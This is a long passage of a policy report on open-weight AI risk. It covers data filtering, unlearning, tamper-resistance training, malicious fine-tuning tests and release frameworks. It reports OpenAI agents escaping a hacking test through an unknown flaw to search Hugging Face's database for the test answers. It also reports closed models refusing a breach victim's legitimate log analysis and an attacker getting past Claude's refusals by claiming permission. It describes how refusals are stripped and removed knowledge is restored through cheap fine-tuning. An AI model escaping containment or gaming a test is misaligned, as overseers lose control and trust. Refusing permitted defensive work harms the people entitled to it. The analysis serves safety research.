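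An August 2026 review by Casper and colleagues of the evidence on each kind of defence cites experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened a model's safeguards. A company can therefore weaken them by accident when it adapts a model to its own paperwork. People who strip the safeguards on purpose get models like the stripped ones in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark. Those models rarely refused anything.

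### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a model from learning a subject is to leave that subject out of its pretraining data. This is hard to do well because the data contains hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read. *Deep Ignorance*, a joint project of the non-profit research group EleutherAI and AISI, is the best-known test of this approach.

The researchers used an AI model to compile a list of specialist terms from 24,453 documents about potentially dangerous biology. A simple program then searched the training text and flagged every document that contained two or more of the terms, which was fewer than 9% of the documents. In the stricter version of the experiment, the researchers discarded all the flagged documents. In the milder version, a small AI classifier also checked the flagged documents for the last part of training and put back the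 ones it classified as harmless. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They tested for dangerous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, reading and common sense did not noticeably fall.

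To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. This took about 10,000 steps, each an update of the weights based on one batch of text. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning the filtered models on unrelated Wikipedia articles restored none of the biology knowledge.

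In absolute terms, 305 million tokens is a small amount, about 0.06% of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 training steps could probably run thousands. Their four attacks took about 17 hours on two accelerators. From this, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a single attack would cost about $50 if the attacker already had suitable text.

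The side effects of filtering are less certain than the test scores suggest. The stricter filter discarded over 8% of the documents, many of them harmless, and losing them might have weakened the models in ways that standard tests miss. The models were also weak for their size, because the researchers stopped training them once they could correctly answer about half the original biology questions. And the questions measure knowledge of facts, so the results don't show how much worse a filtered model would be at guiding someone through laboratory work.

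### Can finer filtering do better?

Discarding a whole document because of one passage wastes the rest of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject, intact. A classifier marked medical tokens based on context, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computing one. During training, a blank marker replaced each medical token, and the model was not trained to predict it.

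The largest model tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about the same as guessing on two medical exams. It lost a little ability in biology and no measurable ability in other subjects. An ordinary model could have reached the same level of medical knowledge with one 7,000th of the computing. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, and an ordinary model could have matched the result with about one 30th of the computing.

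The figure of 7,000 measures how slowly a model learns medicine from the scraps of text that slip past the filter, not the strength of the protection. An attacker can train the model directly on medical papers, which is far quicker. When Glarou and Jaggi (2026) attacked models of about a billion parameters this way in *DETER*, token filtering took only about twice as much text to undo as document filtering.

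When Rathi and Radford taught their models to decline medical questions, the token-filtered model declined them about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered other questions normally. This was unexpected, because a model that has never learned about a danger might have trouble recognising it and so be harder to train to refuse. They think the token-filtered model only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

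Casper and colleagues report that filtering has also worked poorly on narrow scientific topics, and that Wallace and colleagues found it ineffective when they applied it to OpenAI's gpt-oss. Companies seldom publish how much text they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders can't tell why one filter worked and another didn't.

Specialised biological models are an important test of filtering because their developers already rely on it. The developers of two well-known models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viral sequences out of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. One task was to predict how a mutation would affect a protein. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral proteins, but 99% as much on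 other proteins.

The filter was selective and made more difference in larger models. Most of the performance loss came from a single family of viruses, and performance on some others hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, and even for the largest model this cost between $47 and $79 in rented computing. It also slightly worsened performance on non-viral proteins, which wouldn't matter to someone interested only in viruses.

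### Removing knowledge after training

Retraining a large model from scratch is extremely expensive, so developers would much rather delete a subject from a finished one. Researchers call this unlearning. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), adjusts the weights so that text on the unwanted subject produces a meaningless pattern of activity inside the model, while other text produces the same pattern as before. Another method, circuit breaking, similarly diverts the activity that harmful text would normally cause.

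Before any tampering, these methods work about as well as filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking did better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and worse on the harder version, and it did little damage to general ability. But fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology undid its effect, which suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights and that the method had mainly blocked access to it.

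Rathi and Radford found the same weakness with RMU. Their 1.8-billion-parameter RMU model was initially worse at medicine than the filtered models, yet it recovered with a thirteenth of the text that the token-filtered model needed. A low score at release is therefore a poor guide to how a model will perform after others train it further.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers try to make a model resist attack by repeatedly simulating an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusting the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. A related method disturbs the model's internal activity until it produces harmful answers, then trains it not to produce them. To test these defences, researchers fine-tune the model on harmful material and measure how long the bad behaviour or missing knowledge takes to return.

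Inventors of these defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best defences last for only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack the same models. One reason is that each method prepares the model for a narrow class of attacks, and a real attacker can try another. Models that hold out for longer tend to lose general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left one prominent method out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run, and earlier tests had found both problems.

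Casper and colleagues suggested that such methods might work better if developers applied them during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi have since tried a simple version, again with medicine as the stand-in. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text, then used some of what they had removed to push the model away from the subject. Leaving out the details of the optimiser, an ordinary training step is

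θ ← θ − η∇L(ordinary text)

where θ stands for the weights, L is the loss (how badly the model predicts the text), ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. The minus sign makes the model better at predicting the text. After every 50 ordinary steps, they added one in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text)

The number c sets the strength of this step, and was 3 in the largest model. The table compares the methods on models with about a billion parameters. The first two columns show how much the loss on exam questions rose compared with an unfiltered model, so a good defence has a high number for medicine and a low one for biology. The last column shows how much medical text an attacker needed to bring the model's predictions of medical papers back to normal. RMU and suppression were both used in addition to document filtering.

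| Defence | Medicine | Biology | Text needed to undo it (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| RMU after training | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Suppression during pretraining | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, suppression took 20 times as much text to undo as document filtering, up from 3 times in the smallest. It also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than RMU or token filtering. This is the most encouraging result of 2026 for tamper resistance. Still, the 2.09 million tokens needed to undo it are only about as much text as 20 novels, and one modern accelerator could train a model of this size on them in about a minute. These figures aren't comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested models on biology questions.

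Nobody knows how far these trends continue. The largest model in any of these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many. Suppression got harder to undo as models grew, but in the same experiments plain document filtering got slightly easier to undo.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the trouble with hacking

Moonshot tried to remove the ability to exploit software flaws from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at this as training went on. Moonshot traced the improvement to two sources: some security material in the general text used in the middle of training, and some security exercises among the tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

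Moonshot removed the security material from both, kept the general programming material, and compared the resulting model with one trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to gain the ability to run any command.

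| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the new model still gained 48 points over Kimi K3. It would have gained 57 without the removal, so about five-sixths of the improvement came from things Moonshot had kept.

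An attacker could probably also make up the difference by trying again. If every flaw were equally hard and the attempts were independent, success on 81% of flaws within three attempts would mean a 43% chance per attempt, and about 94% within five attempts. Real flaws vary in difficulty, and for some every attempt would fail, so repetition would help less than this.

The skills overlap because programmers and attackers need to understand the same things. To repair a memory error, a programmer must work out how the program goes wrong and what input triggers it. An attacker needs the same knowledge, and must then write more code to exploit the error. A developer could weaken the model further by removing more programming, but programming is one of the main reasons people use it. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of command-line programming, just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%, according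 to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Weapons-related biology is easier to separate because it depends more on particular facts, found in a small share of documents. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open problem because it is harder to separate.

The Kimi case does not test filtering at its strongest, however. K3.1 Pro was made by further training Kimi K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. A model trained without any security material might do worse. The comparison also covers the model as Moonshot released it, and fine-tuning on hacking exercises could well recover some of the lost points.

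AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot wanted only to avoid publishing weights that extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability. By Moonshot's own figures it succeeded, since DeepSeek's open model already scored higher. But a gang needs only a model above the harm threshold, and K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests after Moonshot had reduced its hacking ability.

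### Relearning and looking things up

The main objection to all these defences is that a capable model can regain what the developer removed. A group could retrain it on the missing material or give it the material to read.

The cost of computing is only a small obstacle to retraining. The $50 estimate for *Deep Ignorance* applies to a small model, but the cost rises with the number of parameters used for each token, not with total size. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, 15 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models have, so retraining it on the same amount of text would cost roughly $750. The real bill would be higher, because the attacker would need enough accelerators to hold the whole model and somebody who could train it across all of them.

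Getting good training material may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that their biology questions and documents came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its data and tests. Material on real weapons would take more expertise to collect and would be riskier to ask for. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the text their filter removed. But nobody has measured how good the material needs to be, and in medicine or general biology an attacker could start from published papers. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether the need for data would be much of a barrier, or whether anyone can make a model resistant enough to matter.

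A filtered model needs no retraining to use information it looks up. *Deep Ignorance* included 1,000 questions written from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the relevant summary. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, so the two defences complement each other. However, no combination the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

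One reply is that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model, so a model that only repeats it adds little. This is fair for simple facts but less convincing for a beginner who can't follow the paper, because a model with a good grasp of general biology could explain it. The beginner still has to know which paper to look for, though. Human experts search a technical literature better than novices do, and a model with a gap in its knowledge may search badly for the same reason, although Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. A model that never learned the subject may also be poor at noticing what a paper leaves out or working out why a procedure failed, which is the kind of help a half-trained group would want most.

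Filtering therefore seems most useful against people who use a model without modifying it. One skilled person could restore the knowledge and post the result for everyone else, as people already do with models whose refusals they have removed. But many people have harmless reasons to remove refusals, while far fewer have any reason to teach a model the biology of weapons. Posting such a model openly would also attract police attention. A leak is more likely to start with virologists who retrain a filtered model for their own research and share it with colleagues.

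## Is one more release worth the risk it adds?

Publishing a new model adds little risk if people can already download one about as good, but it could add a lot if the new model would be the first downloadable one above a harm threshold. Researchers call this added risk "marginal risk", and both OpenAI and Meta have relied on it when deciding to publish weights. It is a sensible way to judge a single release but much less reliable for a long series, because each model can look harmless next to the previous one while the total risk keeps growing.

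### Working out what a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the method in six steps. A ransomware gang can serve as an example.

1. Name the threat and the attacker. A five-person gang wants to break into company networks and demand ransoms.
2. Describe the risk that exists already. The gang can buy leaked passwords, use Claude through a stolen key or download an older open model.
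3. List the existing defences, such as software updates, backups and account bans.
4. Look for evidence of what the release would change, given all of that.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to the change.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Suppose the gang would break into 5 of 100 targets without AI, 25 with the best model it can already download, and 28 with the new one. The new model would then help with 23 break-ins, but publishing it would add only 3. In general,

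marginal risk = risk if the developer publishes − risk if it doesn't

The second term includes whatever other developers would do. If a rival is going to publish an equally good model in two months, publishing now makes the extra break-ins start two months earlier and changes little after that.

The result also depends on what else the gang could use. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with older tools, such as web search, and with closed models, but they warn against assuming that closed models are safe. The hacker in Addis Ababa usually got past Claude's objections by claiming he had permission, so a model with no refusals would have added little for him. If Anthropic made its refusals harder to get around, an open model's marginal risk would rise even though the model itself hadn't changed.

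Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images. People were making these with Photoshop long before open image models existed, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open models made it much easier for a non-expert to produce images of a particular person, and many of them ran on an ordinary laptop or phone. The paper rated the marginal risk as low for automatically finding software flaws, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the new ones too, and there was no known case of a criminal succeeding with an open model.

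That second judgement dates from February 2024 and now looks wrong. By 2026, a hacker had connected DeepSeek to software that picked targets and chose which flaws to try, and GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself. The method can still be sound, but developers have to redo the analysis for each release.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' analysis of hacking. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily mistaken. Several members of Kapoor's team worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face, which is a reason to look closely at where they place the burden of proof.

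Within months, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, summarised the six steps. Meta later compared its Code World Model with similar open models before publishing it. Moonshot said it aimed not to extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which follows similar logic. The most detailed public example comes from OpenAI.

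### OpenAI attacks its own model

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could make the model by retraining it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good data and at least $1 million for computing, who could retrain an existing model but not build an equally good one from scratch. Few small groups have that much money, but one well-funded team could retrain the model and share it.

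The researchers first removed the model's refusals, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model could still score as well as before on difficult science questions. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while answering and gave it extra practice at spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, the task where it trailed human experts the most.

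Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model whose refusals they had also removed, and with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Mistakes in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
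| Troubleshooting of unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests by SecureBio, on average | About level | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search |

The training improved the model's hacking very little. The model practised on 264 security puzzles, but no version of it beat o3. On five simulated networks, every model failed completely unless the testers gave it hints. Most failures came from running slow commands, using tools clumsily and stopping too early, not from gaps in security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them, which is probably too many for an attack on a live network.

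OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) bases its safety case on two questions. The first is whether an attacker could raise the model to what OpenAI calls High capability, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach that level even with OpenAI's own training methods. The second is whether publishing the model would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. OpenAI thought it would not, because another open model already scored as well or nearly as well on most tests. These findings contributed to the decision to publish.

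This was a much better test than checking how often the released version refuses, since attackers remove refusals first. But the training dataset was fairly small and contained no real undiscovered software flaws, and the tools were simple. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimated what attackers could already do with those and probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. OpenAI was also testing a product it wanted to publish. The test was reasonable evidence for releasing that model at that time, but it provides very little evidence about later models.

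### How small increases add up

Open models passed that standard within a year or so. None of the models in OpenAI's test could finish a simulated network without hints. By July 2026 Kimi K3 had completed one of AISI's networks by itself, and by December Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on harder ones. The tests used different networks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the change is far too large for that to explain. In general work, Tom's Hardware reported that GLM-5.2 scored 81 on a test of command-line tasks, close behind the closed models Claude Opus 4.8 (85) and GPT-5.5 (84).

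A developer asking OpenAI's second question today would compare its new model with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A model of the same ability would pass easily, though it would have been an enormous jump in August 2025. Developers closed that gap through a series of releases. OpenAI's first question is safer in this respect, because the definition of High capability doesn't change when somebody publishes a stronger model.

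The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the general objection. Bengio and colleagues warn that each release may add an acceptable amount of risk while the increases compound into a large one. If R₀ is the risk at the start and each of n releases raises it by a proportion g, the final risk is

Rₙ = R₀ × (1 + g)ⁿ

If twelve releases each raise the existing risk by 5%, the total rise is about 80% (1.05¹² ≈ 1.80). At 2% each the rise would be 27%, and at 10% the risk would more than triple. Chinese developers published at least seven leading open-weight models between February and November 2026, and at that pace twelve releases would take about a year and a half.

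An increase of 5% would be too small to measure. The laboratory trial with 153 beginners, the largest of its kind, couldn't rule out that AI had more than doubled their success rate. A developer could therefore honestly report no detectable increase for twelve releases in a row.

A release that looks like a minor upgrade can also add far more than 5%, because reliability compounds over a long task. If a break-in has 20 steps, a model that improves from 80% to 84% success at each step will complete about 3.1% of its attempts instead of 1.2%.

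However, the sum holds only if every release adds risk. Many only match what people can already download and add almost none. Defences also improve. If defenders cut the risk by 5% after each release, the risk after twelve releases would be about 3% lower than at the start. And an 80% rise matters little if the starting risk is tiny. A yearly chance of one in a million would become 1.8 in a million, while a 5% chance would become 9%.

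The harder problem is that no single developer can fix this. If Moonshot holds back a model and DeepSeek publishes a similar one a month later, Moonshot has lost customers and delayed the risk by a month. Each company can correctly say that its own decision makes little difference, and the weights still come out.

### What the November 2026 framework proposes

In their framework, Tse and colleagues repeat the warning about successive releases. They ask developers to check periodically whether the overall trend in capabilities has changed the right threshold for publishing.

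They set that threshold by weighing four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what the most dangerous modified version could do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three exceeds what society could withstand. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in two years, once software makers have repaired more flaws and DNA suppliers check more of their orders.

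The developer then sorts the model into one of three zones:

| Zone | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Green | Publishes the weights, with ordinary documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | Restricts access or releases in stages, with further safeguards |
| Red | Suspends the release until a new assessment |

A model gets into the green zone only if stripped and maliciously fine-tuned versions would also be acceptable. Tse and colleagues also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, since its developer can't monitor or ban users. They want developers to retest whenever they change the training data, the training methods or the tools the model can use.

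The red zone is the most useful answer to the problem of risk building up over successive releases. It depends on specified unacceptable outcomes, so a release can't become acceptable just because the previous one was nearly as bad. But the framework doesn't limit the total increase in risk, and it leaves the review to developers, who have a commercial reason to conclude that the threshold hasn't changed.

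However, Tse and colleagues also recommend the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the closed frontier, and lighter ones for models well below it. If closed models improve sharply again, an open model that can attack hospital networks might fall well below the frontier and get only a light check. The framework's zones should prevent this, but only if someone has tested the model enough to know which zone it belongs in.

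A stricter rule would compare every release with the level of risk on a fixed date. Suppose developers agreed that open models should raise a given risk by no more than 20% over its level in, say, January 2027. If each release raised the risk by 5% over the level just before it, the fourth would exceed the limit, bringing the total increase to about 22%. The rule would need a shared way of estimating risk and someone with the authority to block that fourth release.

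### What people get from open weights

The marginal-risk method assesses only the risk that a release adds. Kapoor and colleagues say it doesn't weigh the benefits of releasing a model or the downsides of withholding it.

Privacy is one of the simplest benefits of open weights. A clinic that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' records to another company. The model also still works when the internet connection fails. Lower cost is another benefit. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and open weights let much poorer organisations adapt one for jobs such as legal drafting or medical notes.

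Researchers need weights to study how a model works internally. They also need a version that stays the same, because companies regularly retire closed models, and then nobody can repeat the experiments that used them. Some studies need a model without safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues mention research that simulated how people behave online, including abuse that most closed models would have refused to imitate. Weights aren't always enough, though. Someone who wants to know whether a model learned a prejudice from its training data needs to see the data.

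Big companies rarely find it worthwhile to work on languages with few speakers. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, used open-source speech software and recordings from its own community to build models that transcribe the Māori language. The open software made the project easier, but the broadcaster didn't feel obliged to publish everything in return. It keeps control of the recordings because it wants Māori people to decide how others use them.

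### Depending on a few companies

When a few companies control the only good models, they decide who can use them, at what price and for what purposes. Kapoor and colleagues compare these companies to social media platforms, which set rules for public conversation with little input from users. An open model lets a newspaper, a university or a foreign government choose different rules.

Access to closed models can also disappear. Tom's Hardware described GLM-5.2 as the best model then accessible, partly because an export ban had taken Anthropic's Fable 5 out of use. A company that had built its product on Fable 5 would have had to find a replacement quickly. If the company had built on GLM-5.2 instead, nobody could withdraw the copy already on its own machines.

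Variety also has a safety benefit. If most software relies on one model, a single flaw in that model affects all of that software, much as the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws exposed an enormous number of computers at once. Open weights help only if people use different models. Tse and colleagues point out that a flaw spreads just as widely when many products are built on a few popular open models.

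Open weights also spread some kinds of power better than others. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights will do much to reduce concentration in the chip market. The best open models still come from a few well-funded companies, which could stop publishing them at any time. If a government or company misused a much stronger closed model, an open model several months behind would help journalists and independent experts, but it might not match the closed model in a direct contest such as hacking.

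People on both sides of this argument often have money at stake. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, who wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open source competition". A company that sells access to a closed model does profit when rivals can't give theirs away, which is a good reason to check its evidence carefully but doesn't make the evidence false. Companies that host open models or sell the chips to run them profit from the opposite policy.

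### The Hugging Face breach

After Hugging Face was hacked in July 2026, it found that closed models wouldn't help it work out what had happened. The intruders, active between July 9 and 13, were OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test. OpenAI (2026) says it had been testing them on hacking tasks with weaker refusals than usual, and that they got out through a previously unknown software flaw and searched Hugging Face's database for the test's answers.

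Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions to analyse. It first sent the log to leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because real attack commands look much the same whether the attacker or the victim sends them. The company switched to GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It also avoided sending stolen passwords and other sensitive material to an outside company.

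*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. The source for the refusals is Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun containing and reconstructing the attack with open models when OpenAI's staff got in touch.

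The story holds up, and it is a real example of open weights helping a defender. A second-rate model can be enough for defenders too, since GLM-5.2 wasn't the best model available but was good enough to read a log.

Hugging Face's experience is weaker evidence for publishing every model. The refusals were the problem, and a closed model that recognised the company as a legitimate victim could have done the analysis. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models. But a victim that hasn't joined such a programme before an attack may lose time applying, and it would still have to send its data to someone else. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

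Sacks said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 serious security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on, and he concluded more broadly that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble. This is more an argument for making models refuse less than for releasing their weights. It also leaves out what attackers can do with models that refuse less. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many other models stripped of their safeguards online.

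### Holding back only the strongest models

Seger and colleagues accept that open publication has usually been good for software, but they don't expect the same for highly capable AI. When somebody finds a flaw in an open-source program, others can often fix it, and the update protects everyone who installs it. Finding out why a model behaves dangerously is harder, the fix is seldom simple, and a criminal won't install it. Seger and colleagues would therefore withhold some of the most capable models at first and publish them later if defences catch up. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced technology, would also withhold the weights of the most capable models.

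Other proposed ways of getting the benefits of open release include gradual release, special access for researchers and auditors, and giving the public a say in how companies develop AI. These would provide some of the benefits much better than others.

| Benefit of open weights | Could restricted access provide it? |
|---|---|
| Outside testing | Mostly, if the developer admits its critics |
| Research on how a model works | Partly, for approved researchers |
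| Low cost | Partly, through discounts or free access |
| Small languages | Partly, if customers can fine-tune the model |
| Help during a cyberattack | Partly, for defenders approved in advance |
| Private and offline use | Only if the user gets a copy |
| Independence from the developer | No |

The last two rows are difficult, but the uses in them rarely require the strongest model. A clinic can write its notes and a broadcaster can transcribe Māori with a year-old model. A policy that withholds only the most capable weights would not affect these uses. It would do more harm where people compete with someone who has the best model, including in defence against hackers.

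Supporters of publication should also judge benefits, like risks, by what one more release adds. If several good open models already exist, another adds little danger, but it may not add much privacy or independence either. Both sides have a strong argument when a new model is the first to do something useful and also the first to do something dangerous.

A developer that isn't sure can wait, since it can publish later but can't take a model back. To use invented figures, suppose publishing brings benefits worth $2 billion a year and has a 1% chance of leading to a disaster. A three-month delay costs about $500 million. If three months of testing would certainly reveal the danger, the delay is worthwhile whenever the disaster would cost more than $50 billion. If the chance is 0.01%, the disaster would have to cost more than $5 trillion. People who agree about the benefits can therefore still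 disagree completely about waiting, because they estimate the risk differently.

### Control or distribution

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, distinguishes risks that call for control from risks that call for distribution. A pathogen that a small group could release calls for control, because one group is enough to cause a disaster. Distribution is needed when the danger comes from too few people having AI, as when a company or government has so much of it that nobody can resist.

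Open weights increase the risk of misuse by small groups but somewhat reduce the risk that only governments and their suppliers will have the strongest models, so no release policy is safest in every respect. Someone who worries mainly about pandemics will want fewer people to have these models, while someone whose government reads private messages may reasonably fear leaving them to governments and their suppliers alone.

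The distinction also suggests treating some abilities differently from others. Almost nobody needs a model that can guide a beginner through making a weapon, so withholding that ability deprives the public of very little. People need strong general reasoning, translation and programming to be independent of a few companies. Withholding the first ability and releasing the others would be an easy compromise if developers could separate them, but they can do so only partly for biology and much less well for hacking.

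Much of the dispute over releases is about facts. People disagree about how much an open model would increase a small group's chance of success, especially if its members have some relevant training. They also disagree about whether a rival would soon publish an equally good model anyway. If so, one company's restraint makes little difference, but an agreement could make a large one if only two or three companies can build such models. Finally, they disagree about how much defenders would do with the extra time if a release were delayed. A delay helps much more if hospitals use it to repair their systems.

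Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. One person may think a 1% chance of killing a million people outweighs cheaper software and better medical notes for a billion. Another may think that people always live with such small risks, and that giving up a useful technology to avoid one sets a bad precedent. They may also disagree about whom to trust. Withholding weights leaves companies and governments with power they could abuse, while publishing them relies on strangers not to do something terrible.

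The answer also depends on who has the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues found too little evidence that open models had increased most kinds of misuse, and asked for better studies. Seger and colleagues want a rigorous risk assessment before a developer publishes. When nobody has measured a model's dangers, Kapoor's approach tends to favour publishing and Seger's tends to favour waiting. Demanding proof of safety for an ordinary model that resembles a dozen others would waste time. For the first open model that might cross a harm threshold, it seems fairer to put the burden on the developer, because the people a mistake would harm had no part in the decision and can't undo it.

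## What can governments, developers and defenders still do?

Governments, developers and defenders can act at four points: before a developer publishes the weights, while copies spread, when somebody runs the model, and at the target of an attack. A decision before release affects every possible user. But the strongest open-weight models now come from China, so that decision belongs mainly to a few Chinese companies and their government. Other countries have more control over companies that host large models for customers, sellers of dangerous materials, and the repair of vulnerable software.

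### Testing and staged release

Testing a model before release is useful because the developer can still decide to withhold it. For an open-weight model, testers should first remove the refusals, since attackers will. Testing protects the public only if a bad result can delay publication. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, but neither government had the power to stop a Chinese company from publishing them.

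Developers also disagree about which models are too dangerous to publish. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compares two models from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The May update of DeepSeek's R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests, and anyone could download it. General tests don't measure skill with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than its score suggests, but no common standard required DeepSeek to test for that skill.

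Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered scheme in which a model's openness depends on how safe it has been shown to be. Most models would stay freely downloadable. If a model exceeded a set risk threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, after applying for access much as they now do for genetic data from the UK Biobank. Other researchers could experiment with it in a "sandbox" without receiving the weights. If a developer couldn't release a model safely in any of these ways, it would keep the model to itself.

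The tier for vetted downloads is the weakest, because a single leak has the same effect as publication. Meta's LLaMA leaked within about a week of its release to researchers in 2023. Suppose each approved researcher has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the file or having it stolen. The chance of at least one leak within a year is about 5% with 50 researchers and 63% with 1,000. A sandbox avoids most of this risk, but people who need to work offline can't use it.

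A developer can also release a model in stages. Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. Staging only delays small groups' access, so its value depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

Governments need enough staff to test models quickly. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former head of AI diplomacy at the US State Department recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. The article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing, including of Chinese models. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a related weakness in a proposed American framework that would make CAISI's tests mandatory. Under the framework, CAISI couldn't block a release,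 and the developer could go ahead if the tests missed a deadline. Late warnings are a bigger problem for open-weight models because a developer can withdraw a closed model but can't recall weights it has already released.

General AI testers may also know too little about weapons. Özcan and colleagues suggest pairing government AI institutes with intelligence and biosecurity agencies, so that testers can use classified information and pass on guidance without revealing its details.

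### How Europe treats open models

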